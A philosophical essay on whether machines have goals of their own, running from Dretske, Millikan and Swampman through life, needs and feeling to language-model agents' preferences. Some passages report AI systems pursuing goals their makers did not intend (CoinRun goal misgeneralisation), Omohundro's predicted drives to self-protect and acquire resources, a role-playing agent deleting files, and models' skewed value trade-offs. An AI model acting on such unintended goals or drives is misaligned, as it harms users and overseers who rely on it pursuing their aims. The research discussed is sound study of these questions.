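Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal acts for reasons of its own only if it has learned the behavior, and that selection is not enough. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, because moths with that wiring survived. Dretske thought this explains why there are moths with such wiring, but not why a particular moth dives. Suppose instead that a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a tone sounds. A state in its brain that registers the tone gradually comes to control the pressing, and it does so because of what it registers. In a thermostat, an engineer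 made the equivalent connection between the metal strip and the boiler.

This makes reinforcement learning look like a better source of goals than programming. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which teaches a system to match correct answers, are not. He thought both kinds met Dretske's conditions, because both learn which outputs to produce in response to which inputs. But supervised learning only improves the response to each input, while reinforcement learning also takes account of how an output affects the inputs that follow. For example, the simple learner on the grid comes to prefer moving up from (1,1) because that move leads to a reward seven moves later, even though the move never earns one directly.

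In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Butlin argued that systems that also search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. The simple learner has no such model, so it cannot search ahead.

Samuel could object that a programmer still chose the reward. But the rat did not choose to find food rewarding either, so the objection would apply to animals as much as to machines.

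The view that only learning can give a machine a goal of its own has a more awkward problem. The simple learner's table contains 88 numbers, four for each of the 22 free squares. A programmer could work out the same numbers on paper and type them into an identical machine. The two machines would then be alike in every part and would make the same moves, even if both went on learning, yet on this view only the first would have a goal of its own. The view looks stranger still when applied to the planning machine, which did not learn its goal but stores it far more plainly than the learner does.

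### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme duplicate. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On Millikan's theory, none of its states represents anything yet, so it does not have the goal of getting home, even though it would take the bridge if the road were flooded.

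Many people take this as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders reply that they want to discover what representation is in real creatures, not what we would say about imaginary ones. Chemists can likewise hold that water is H2O without worrying about an imaginary liquid that only looks like water. This is a fair defence of a biological theory, since every real animal has a history.

A machine's history is less helpful for deciding what it is doing now. The past can affect the planning machine's next move only through the machine's current state. If lightning produced an exact duplicate, complete with camera and motor, an engineer could change the duplicate's stored number and watch it head for the new square. The duplicate would strive in the middle sense if Newell was right that the number represents a square because of how the program uses it, but if Millikan was right, it would need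 a history first.

Chance can also supply a goal in a more realistic case. Suppose the programmer has the planning machine draw its goal square at random and never looks at the result. The machine then heads for a square that nobody chose. Millikan's theory can handle this case, because the search program has a history and gives the stored number its role. Samuel's theory has more difficulty. He could say that the programmer intended the machine to go to whichever square was drawn, but the machine's stored number, not that intention, specifies the square.

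### The coin at the end of the level

A machine can also learn to pursue something that its makers neither specified nor left to chance. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent could still jump over obstacles as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. As Fourie explains, this retained skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from other failures in new situations, where a system may act at random or stop working.

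The owner of Wiener's bottle factory gave his machine the wrong instruction. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward whether to prefer the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

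Shah and colleagues, also in 2022, described another example, an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too, although this reduced its reward. The maze network that sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese came from the same research as the CoinRun agent. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that favouring training levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result made such failures less common but did not always prevent them.

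Samuel allowed that a machine might produce something nobody had put into it if it malfunctioned. In CoinRun, the hardware and the training program worked as their makers intended, but the resulting agent ran past the coin. Hill notes that people who warn of AI "going rogue" may mean either that it turns against humanity or that it does something undesirable that its programmers did not anticipate. The CoinRun agent did only the second, but that is enough to show that a machine's apparent goal can differ from its programmer's.

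It does not follow that the agent has a goal of its own. Nobody gave it the purpose of reaching the end of the level, so this is not a derived goal, but it could still be an attributed one. The agent's behaviour may be described as well by "run right and jump over obstacles", which is close to the reflex machine's rule, as by "get to the end". An experimenter could begin to distinguish the two by building a level whose end is on the left. The maze network offers better evidence of an inner goal, but the channels that Mini and colleagues edited track the cheese rather than the corner, and the cheese is what the network's trainers wanted it to reach.

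Theories based on history may even imply that the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin. Training strengthened its habits because they led to the coin, which produced the reward. On a theory like Millikan's, an agent that runs past the coin could therefore be making a mistake, like a frog that snaps at a lead pellet because its ancestors fed on small, dark, moving insects. Such a theory might describe what the agent is supposed to do, but it would be a poor guide to what the agent will do, since the agent ignores a coin it could easily reach.

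If researchers found an internal state that represented the end of the level, and could redirect the agent by changing that state, they would have good evidence that the agent had the goal of reaching the end. This evidence would be just as good if the agent's trainers had intended it to go there.

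## Whether striving needs something at stake

If the planning machine fails to reach its square, someone can clear the grid and restart the machine unharmed, but a thirsty walker who fails to find a stream may die. A critic can therefore accept that the stored number is the machine's own goal and still deny that the machine strives, because it has nothing to lose.

If "striving" is meant in its strong sense, the objection applies to premise 4, that striving requires only an organisation that pursues a goal. In that sense, reaching the goal has to matter to the system itself. Water matters to the walker both because she will be worse off without it and because she will feel thirsty. One can happen without the other. A houseplant is worse off without water, but few people think it feels anything.

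### Computers that don't give a damn

Writing about language in 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains that he thought computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience has diminished or enlarged it. But some stories make sense only to someone who knows guilt, shame or embarrassment. For example, someone translating an account of an embarrassing incident has to understand why it was embarrassing.

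Language models now translate such stories well, though hardly anyone believes that they have ever been embarrassed. Haugeland could reply that the models draw on the writing of people who have. That may explain their success, but it also makes skill with language a poor test of caring, so the claim that computers don't care needs a different argument.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in a lecture that robots will not take over the world, because they don't care. She held that no computer has motives as people do, and that even "indifferent" may be the wrong word for something that could never have desired anything. Peter Hankins, who discussed the lecture on his blog Conscious Entities, agreed that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but did not think Boden's explanation, which relied largely on social factors, showed why. He replied that a child who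 somehow grew up alone would still have motives, and that computers can interact with people and with each other. To dismiss those interactions as not really social, he argued, risks assuming the conclusion. He also doubted that a machine has to care to be dangerous, since a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road.

One of his readers thought that a robot vacuum cleaner looking for a power outlet when its charge runs low is exactly like a hungry person. Another answered that the robot is only a clever arrangement of switches and no more wants power than a lamp wants to give light. That argument proves too much, because it would equally show that a brain doesn't want anything.

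A third reader suggested that a system cares only if it weighs its goals against each other. He contrasted mammals with the *Sphex* wasp, which drags its prey to the nest and inspects the nest before taking the prey inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, and it will repeat this while its young go unfed. Whether a system weighs its goals is a sensible test of flexibility, but not of whether anything is at stake, because a delivery company's scheduling program can weigh hundreds of goals and lose nothing if it misses them all.

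### The argument from life

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas offered a reason why animals have something to lose. He was replying to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's claim that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one, and argued that the torpedo only serves a purpose because its sensor controls its rudder directly. An animal's interest in what it senses comes between its sensing and its moving. For instance, a hungry dog and a well-fed dog may smell the same meat, but only the hungry one gets up.

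An engineer could imitate the dogs by making a robot ignore its charger until its battery runs low. But Jonas traced the animal's interest to metabolism, which the robot does not have. An animal's body continually breaks down and rebuilds itself, and the animal exists only as long as this process continues. The torpedo exists just as securely in a warehouse as on its way to a ship. Jonas concluded that only living things have needs and act on them.

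The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, almost stop metabolising for years and revive when they get wet. Jonas could say that a dried tardigrade needs nothing until it revives, but then he would have to say the same about a switched-off machine. The difference between them would then lie in what each does when it is active.

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" for the way a living thing continually produces its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes the proteins that build its membrane, and the membrane keeps those proteins together. Maturana and Varela at first called autopoietic systems purposeless and regarded talk of their goals as an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in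 2002 he and Andreas Weber drew on Jonas to argue that a system that must produce itself has a point of view from which some things are good for it and others bad.

Farnsworth, in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, makes the idea of self-production more exact. He calls a system a "Kantian whole" if the existence of each part depends on the existence of the whole. His model is a set of chemical reactions that take in raw materials from outside and meet two conditions:

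- A molecule belonging to the set catalyses every reaction, meaning that it makes the reaction go much faster without being used up.
- The reactions make all the set's molecules from the raw materials and from each other.

A small example has four raw materials, A, B, C and D. A and B combine into AB only with the help of CD, and C and D combine into CD only with the help of AB. AB and CD both slowly break down, but while the raw materials last, each helps to replace the other. If the supply of A stops, no new AB forms. Once the last AB has broken down, no new CD can form either, and the remaining CD breaks down too.

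The planning machine's parts don't depend on each other in this way. If its camera fails, its gates will still be there next year. Farnsworth makes the same point about Mars rovers. They operate far from anyone, but people gathered their materials, assembled them and programmed their goals, so he regards them as tools, like hammers. To him, a rover seems to be a Kantian whole only together with its design team. Kenton and colleagues drew a similar boundary around the thermostat and its designers.

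The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), arguing that organisms and algorithms have radically different architectures. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their "hardware" and "software" are tightly integrated. He considers the architecture of AI systems "too flat" for natural agency, however large their models become, because it lacks what he calls hierarchical circularity. In a cell, for example, genes specify proteins, and some of those proteins read and copy the genes. The planning machine's search runs on gates that the search never makes or repairs.

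Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, so even identifying the relevant problems is hard. The planning machine's world is small because its programmer decided in advance that walls matter and the colour of the floor does not.

The argument from life can be set out as follows.

1. An outcome matters to a system only if it makes the system better or worse off by a standard that no maker or observer supplied.
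2. Only a system that has to keep producing itself has such a standard.
3. A computer running a program does not produce itself.
4. Therefore nothing matters to a computer running a program.

### Present computers and possible ones

No computer built so far produces itself, but this is an engineering limitation. Farnsworth himself describes the lack of closure as the main obstacle for "present-day artificial robots". He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann designed automata that reproduce as patterns of information. They cannot assemble material parts, and they rely on a programmer for the first copy. A physical version would have to build itself from simple components.

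Suppose engineers build a computer-controlled factory on the Moon. The factory mines ore, makes chips and motors, and replaces its own worn parts, including the computer's. After some decades, none of the original parts are left. The computer is still a mechanical computer, but the factory now produces itself. If the program made too many mistakes, the chips that run it would wear out and nothing would replace them.

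Farnsworth might object that people built the first version of the factory. That would rule the factory out because of its history, not because of anything about computers, and an exact duplicate that arose by chance would qualify. He also allows that a system may be able to determine its own rules without building its own body.

To exclude all computers, the argument would also need the premise that a system whose software can be separated from its hardware can never produce itself in the right way. Jaeger's remarks about integration suggest something like this. Although the same program could run on chips or gears, the program in the lunar factory directs the making of the chips that run it, a loop of the kind Jaeger finds in cells. He could reply that the loop is too crude, because a processor's rules stay fixed while almost everything in a cell can change. But that is a difference of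 degree, much like the one Bennett found between computers and animals. Jaeger also limits his conclusion to the current algorithmic framework of AI research.

The claim that only self-producing systems have a standard of their own is more doubtful. A parent who runs into a burning house for a child cares about something other than their own survival. A salmon that swims home to spawn and die does too, in a way. Defenders of the argument can reply that such concerns arose in creatures that first had to keep themselves alive. That may be true, but explaining where the concerns came from doesn't show that only such creatures can have them.

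Self-production also doesn't seem to be enough for anything to matter. The molecules AB and CD keep each other in existence, but it would be strange to feel sorry for them when A runs out. Farnsworth, who writes about free will, says it requires more than closure. The system must also have a model of itself, which it uses to calculate the results of its possible actions, and a goal generated inside the system for choosing among them. He thinks that fairly simple organisms may qualify if they can learn, and that consciousness doesn't seem to be necessary.

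### Logic, wants and fields

The biologist Daniel McShea reached a similar conclusion about computers with an argument that does not depend on life. In *Machine wanting* (2013) he argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions. Logic leads only from propositions to other propositions, so it cannot produce a want, and a machine that worked by pure logic would never want anything.

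The argument goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. If it is raining and I am outside without shelter, I can infer that I will get wet, but not that I should care. On his Duke University research page, *Teleology*, McShea imagines a bear charging at a purely logical being in the woods. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it has no fear and no concern for its existence. A normal person wants to survive, and only then reasons about whether to run, yell or climb a tree.

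McShea seems right that logic cannot derive a goal from facts alone, but a computer is not a purely logical being, because it can also contain a goal. The planning machine stores its goal separately from its map instead of deducing one from the other, and its search only works out how to reach the goal. Hume described the same division of labour. If someone erased the goal and left the map, the machine would have a record of every wall but no reason to move, like the being in the woods.

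McShea needs to explain how a want differs from a stored number. He proposes that every goal-directed system consists of a small entity moving inside a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the target ship. The sound directs the torpedo wherever it starts and wherever it strays, which explains its plasticity and persistence. McShea suggests that a want is a large field of activity in the brain, surrounding the smaller mechanisms that produce thought and movement. Someone driving to the post office may stop to take a phone call and detour around a closed road, but the want remains and directs them back. He thinks this fits our experience of wants, which change slowly and can't simply be decided on.

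The planning machine has something similar in the numbers that its search writes on the squares, which direct it from wherever someone pushes it. The field exists only in the machine's memory, but *Machine wanting* concedes that containment can be virtual, so ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants. McShea sees reasons to believe that physical containment works better, and thinks it may require new hardware. On the five-by-five grid, physical containment would make no difference to behaviour. If engineers laid the 25 circuits of the version without software under the 25 squares, the spreading signal would physically surround the machine, and the machine would make the same moves.

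A more basic difficulty with the proposal is that fields are everywhere. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it. They reserve agency for systems that contain both a directing field and the thing it directs. These include bacteria but also hurricanes, whose rotating winds direct the eye that forms inside them. A hurricane even uses warm air to maintain itself, yet nobody thinks that reaching land matters to it. Babcock and McShea say that goal-directedness requires no intentions and that agency doesn't depend on desire.

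In Babcock and McShea's own example, a dung beetle uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to keep a steady course away from the dung pile. It gets lost when experimenters block its view of the sky. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light directs the beetle. But the same light could guide a beetle in any direction, so this beetle's course away from the pile must depend on something in the beetle.

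Babcock and McShea also separate agency from what is good for the agent. When a bacterium follows a trail of food, the food partly controls it, so they think it has less agency than a bacterium wandering where there is no food to detect. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio tie agency to self-maintenance, and Babcock and McShea expect them to deny that the wandering is agency, because it does nothing to keep the bacterium alive. A bacterium far from food has its existence at stake, but on the field account that doesn't affect its agency.

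The field account therefore describes how a want might guide behaviour without explaining why anything matters to the creature that has the want. In a talk abstract, McShea (2016) wrote that his account suggested a strategy for investigating wants in the brain, but that the strategy was vague and he had no idea how to carry it out.

### Giving machines needs

If machines lack needs, engineers could try to build them in. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is how a body keeps conditions such as its temperature within limits it can survive. Most engineers make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio wanted to make them vulnerable. They suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that damage would threaten the robot and register in its controls. They hoped such a robot would develop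 an equivalent of feelings, which would indicate how well it was doing and help it judge new situations.

Other researchers have worked out how needs could drive learning. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an animal finds an outcome rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal's internal state closer to an ideal. In a robot with two needs, let e be how far its battery is below the ideal charge and h how far its temperature is above the ideal, each in suitable units. Its total need can then be

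D = √(e² + h²),

and the reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it.

Suppose that e is 4 and h is 3, so D is 5. If the robot charges, e falls to 0 but h rises to 4, so D becomes 4 and the reward is 1. If it rests, it cools to the ideal temperature but uses a unit of charge, so D stays at 5 and the reward is 0. Charging is therefore better. But if the battery is full when h is 3, charging would raise D from 3 to 4, for a reward of −1, while resting would lower it to 1, for a reward of 2. The value of charging depends on the robot's state, just as the value of food to an animal depends on how hungry it is.

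A programmer could run the same calculation on a desktop computer that is plugged into the wall, with e and h as two numbers in its memory. These needs are simulated, so the ideal temperature is whatever the programmer sets it to. If she changes it from 40 degrees to 400, then 400 is ideal. The same change would be a mistake in a robot made of soft plastic, whose needs are real, because the robot would melt. Changing the number, whether the program or the maker does it, doesn't change which temperatures keep the robot working.

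The soft robot therefore has a standard of its own, in one sense, although it doesn't produce itself, which counts against the claim that only self-producing systems have one. Defenders of the argument from life can answer that melting is bad only for the people who wanted a working robot. A car's engine will seize up without oil, and nothing matters to the car. But the car does nothing about its oil, while the robot detects that it is overheating and acts to prevent damage that would stop it pursuing any goal.

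Software can also have something real to lose. In about 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a system in which short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory. When the memory filled up, the system deleted some of them, mostly the oldest and those that had made errors. The deletions were real, even though the programs' world was artificial. Still, it is hard to believe that being deleted mattered to programs a few dozen instructions long. Being able to perish is not enough to make survival matter to something, whether it is made of molecules or instructions.

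Some philosophers think that Man and Damasio start at the wrong level, because the robot's transistors would still need nothing. AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, builds on a 2017 suggestion by Dennett, who had come to think that a genuine mind needs an architecture whose parts have simpler forms of caring and agency themselves. Neurons, for instance, have to get energy and stay alive. The speaker proposes that complex desires must consist of simpler ones, and that AlphaGo lacks real cares, or "skin in the game", because its parts have none.

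This proposal contradicts the idea that programmers can stack layers on parts that pursue nothing until the whole machine pursues something. But neurons are made of molecules, which want nothing, so at some level things that don't care must combine into something that does. If that can happen between molecules and cells, the proposal needs a reason why it can't happen between transistors and a robot. Parts that care might make for more flexible wholes, but while that would be a reason to build machines from such parts, it wouldn't prove that nothing else could care.

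Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, raises a more practical doubt. Many people think robots need something like emotion to narrow down their options, since nobody can consider every possible action in a changing world. Moss points out that emotion in organisms belongs to evolved biological systems, and traces it back to single cells moving towards some things and away from others. He expects autonomous robots to be nothing like us. That seems likely, but they could still have needs, even if those needs differ from ours.

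### Caring and feeling

For the philosopher Carissa Véliz, a soft robot that felt nothing would not be striving, even if it avoided every fire. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she responds to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz considers the word "drives" misleading because humans feel the pull of their drives, whereas an algorithm is driven only in a figurative sense. She holds that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull.

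Véliz's claim seems too strong if it covers all reasons. The planning machine turns back when a wall blocks its route, and the wall is a reason to turn back if the machine has to reach its square. Her claim is more plausible for moral agency, which is her main concern. The machine never finds its task worthwhile, and it cannot ask whether it should be doing something else.

Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, rejects the argument that machines cannot have emotions because they cannot have feelings. He argues that certain emotions, such as anger, require a judgement, and that a machine with general intelligence could make such judgements. He denies that these emotions also require a particular feeling or bodily state, citing how people regulate their emotions. For example, someone may breathe slowly until their heart stops pounding and still be angry about an insult.

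McShea's purely logical being is a problem for this view, because it correctly judges that the bear will kill it and doesn't care. Vaidya could answer that anger involves a different judgement, that someone has done wrong. But the being could presumably conclude that too and still not care. A judgement seems to amount to anger only if it affects what the system tries to do, and it is disputed whether the system must also feel that effect.

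Feeling alone isn't enough either. Some people with brain damage have a condition called pain asymbolia. They report that a pinprick hurts, but they don't mind it and may even smile. If they are describing their experience correctly, a person can feel pain without caring about it. One could object that they lack another feeling, the unpleasantness of pain. But they also lack the usual tendency to avoid pain, so the condition doesn't show which loss explains their indifference.

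Hankins posed a dilemma for anyone who says that computers lack motives because they lack feelings. If feelings help to cause behaviour, they must be part of the natural world, so machines could in principle have them. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could motivate anyone. But computers might still lack feelings, because software can't produce every process that a machine could carry out. Digestion is a natural process with effects, and an engineer could build a machine that digests, but no one could make a laptop digest by installing a program. Feelings might likewise depend on particular materials, as Searle believed.

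Other philosophers define desire without mentioning feeling. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that to desire something is to represent it as a reward, in a way that drives a certain kind of learning. He based this theory on the brain's reward system and treated pleasure and movement as common effects of desire. A machine trained by reinforcement learning could meet his condition if it represented what it was rewarded for. Similarly, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* treats it as plausible that Tesber, an imaginary AI system, has an intrinsic desire to maximise profit when it is on the road.

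List makes the most careful case for separating agency from consciousness, and he begins with companies instead of machines. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), he argued that a company can be an agent because it has goals, forms beliefs and acts on them, although it probably has no conscious experience. Its goals can even differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors will expand their business only if demand is strong and a loan is affordable. The first believes both, the second believes only that demand is strong, and the third believes only that the loan is affordable. If they vote on each question separately, both pass two to one and the company expands, although two of the three directors think it should not.

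The example supports List's claim that a system can pursue an end without having feelings of its own. It gives less support to the idea that an end can matter where nobody feels anything. Bankruptcy matters because employees lose their jobs and owners lose their money. If every person connected with a company died and its computers kept trading, it would be much less clear that the company's survival mattered to anyone, including the company itself.

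Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, takes a position between Véliz and List. He argues that people's felt states give their thoughts a meaning that comes directly from the world and let them control their own actions. He thinks engineers could build states that serve both functions without being felt. His opening example is Tik-Tok, a copper robot in L. Frank Baum's Oz books that has no feelings and depends on others to wind it up. If an engineer gave Tik-Tok a sensor on its spring and an arm that reaches the key, it would act on a need of its own, and on Kyambadde's view some of its states might function as hunger does in people.

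If caring requires feeling, the improved Tik-Tok strives only in the middle sense, and running down is no worse for it than for a clock. Adding sensors or goals will not make it strive in the strong sense unless they also make it feel. If caring requires only a need and an internal state that registers the need and guides action, Tik-Tok already strives in the strong sense, and so does the soft robot if it works as Man and Damasio intended. The planning machine does not strive in the strong sense on either view. An engineer could give it a need by adding a battery and a program for looking after the battery, but nobody knows how to make it feel or how to check whether it does.

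## How far language-model agents have goals

An engineer can find the planning machine's goal by reading six bits in its store. It is much harder to say what a language-model agent is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. Such an agent uses a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks on a computer. Like the planning machine, it has layers, and a goal could be in any of several places.

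### From predicted words to actions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how the network predicts text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists for earlier tokens. These updates can let the list for "sat" record that a cat did the sitting. The network uses the final list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

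Developers first train the network on existing text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to whatever came next in that text. They then train it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly, and often reward it for completing tasks. The user of the finished model writes a prompt that states a task. To make an agent, a programmer adds a loop. When the network produces a command in an agreed format, the loop carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the network again.

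Predicting the next word seems to be one of the network's functions rather than its goal, much as defence may be a function of a stag's antlers. The training procedure measured prediction errors and corrected them, but nothing does this when the finished network runs, because a new conversation has no correct next word to compare the output with.

The prompt is a better place to look for a goal. Suppose it contains a map of the five-by-five grid and the sentence "Go to (5,5)". If someone changes the sentence to "Go to (5,1)", a competent agent will head for that corner instead, just as the planning machine did when its stored number changed. But the sentence works as a goal only because of how the network responds to it. If a knight in a story said the same words, the network might just continue the story.

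Training can also give a model tendencies that aren't stated in any prompt, such as being helpful or keeping answers short. These may be as hard to locate as the preferences of the simple learner on the grid. The loop has no goal of its own, but without it the network could describe a route and never detect a wall across it. An agent might therefore strive in the middle sense even though neither its network nor its loop would do so alone.

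### Beliefs, desires and communication

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that some language agents already have beliefs and desires, according to leading theories of both. They discussed a simulated town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues had built. A language model controlled each character, using a written record of the character's observations and plans. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, the news spread, and five of them turned up.

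Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the written plans and goals guide what a character does next, much as desires and intentions guide people. This is a good case for the middle sense of striving, because anyone can read the goal and change it. If Park had given the character the idea of going fishing instead, there would presumably have been no party. However, the argument applies to the whole agent and leaves open whether the network has any beliefs or desires without the written record.

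Goldstein and Levinstein held that beliefs and desires require internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and found much better evidence that language models have the representations than the dispositions. In one study, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Classifiers given only the network's activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations that encoded a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

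The Othello network's developers trained it only to predict moves, and it came to represent the board because that helped it predict them. This is also evidence against the claim that language models can't represent anything because developers train them only to predict text. But representing the board is not the same as wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein thought language models' behaviour in games suggested that they make plans, but did not think the evidence settled whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

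In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. The words in a library get their meaning from the people who wrote them. But a model can invent a name for something that no writer has named, and then use it consistently. Lederman and Mahowald pointed out that this would be easy to explain if the model had intentions. They also considered interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They thought there was some evidence that language models meet that standard.

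Keith Frankish, another philosopher, asked which desires these would be. Someone who tells a tourist the way to the station usually wants the tourist to get there, and this fits with other things she cares about. A chatbot can give the same directions, but it is hard to say why it would want to inform anyone. Frankish suggested that it is only playing a "chat game", making suitable contributions to a conversation. The question is less pressing for agents, because an agent that asks for a password may need it to finish installing a program.

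Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker who means something intends to affect a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. If models have no such intentions, a model that produces the sentence "I want to reach the corner" hasn't told anyone what it wants. That would be a reason to distrust models' statements about their goals, but it wouldn't show that they have none, because a dog or a child too young to talk can want to go out without meaning anything in Grice's sense.

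### Playing a part

A language model can write as a nurse in one conversation and as a burglar in the next. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we should understand chatbots as playing roles, and used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer the questions and finally name an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it seems never to have chosen one.

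Perhaps language models have goals only in the way they have objects in mind during this game. An investigator could similarly test an agent's goal by restarting the agent many times from the same point. If it worked towards a different outcome each time, its earlier behaviour would be poor evidence that it had been pursuing any one of them.

The objection that a model is only playing a role is weaker when a program carries out the model's commands, because the role-play then has real effects. A model playing a burglar might delete someone's files. An actor playing a burglar won't take real jewellery, because he has goals of his own that limit the performance. If a model has nothing comparable, the role's goal is the only one guiding its actions. Role-play is therefore a reason to doubt that a model has lasting goals of its own, but an agent can still have a goal while it plays the role.

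### Whether a model's preferences stay the same

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that belong to the model and not just to a role it plays. They listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders.

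If a model chose by tossing a coin, its choices among three outcomes would go round in a circle a quarter of the time, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples did so. Mazeika and colleagues then assigned each outcome a utility, which varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². On this assumption, the probability of choosing x over y is

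Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the more accurately a formula of this kind predicted its choices.

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) concluded that value systems "emerge" in language models. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

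Consistency alone is weak evidence of a goal, since a price list is consistent but has no goal. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In other tests, larger models tended to value a situation by its likely outcomes, but not when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. These results suggest that the preferences affect more than one kind of answer. But naming a painting is still an answer to a question, and none of these tests required the model to overcome an obstacle.

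A more direct criticism is that the preferences depend on the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They presented some questions on their own and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the rates at which they would exchange one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in some region as worth two in another, a change of that size could make it worth about five.

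Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare countries, such as by which has the more interesting culture. In 60 comparisons between contexts for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose significantly differently in 33, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 15. This counts somewhat against the idea that larger models simply have more settled values. They may be more consistent within a task and also better at adapting to a new one.

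The models may be like a ghostwriter, who would give different answers in a school essay and a Reddit post without any change in what she wants. That is plausible, particularly since the instructions asked the models to reason within the writing task. But a question asked on its own may just be one more writing task, so we also need a reason to think that the answer reveals the model's own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues found that answers in this plain setting differed from the average of the others. All five models, for example, ranked richer countries higher there than they did on average across the settings.

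Other studies have mixed results. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that presenting the same moral choice in several wordings reveals inconsistencies that a single wording hides. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' stated preferences differ substantially from those their choices reveal. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares about 150,000 model responses with data from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and finds that advanced models converge on a "highly concentrated" set of values. The models may share values, or their developers may have trained them to give similar answers to questions about values.

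The broad rankings are more likely than the exact exchange rates to belong to the model itself, because an agent might follow one rate while writing an essay and another while planning a hospital's budget.

### How hard a model tries

When a prompt sets a goal, it is easier to say what the agent should be doing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities to pursue such a goal. A model that fails a task may not be able to do it, or may not have made much effort. To separate the two, they defined goal-directedness as

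(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

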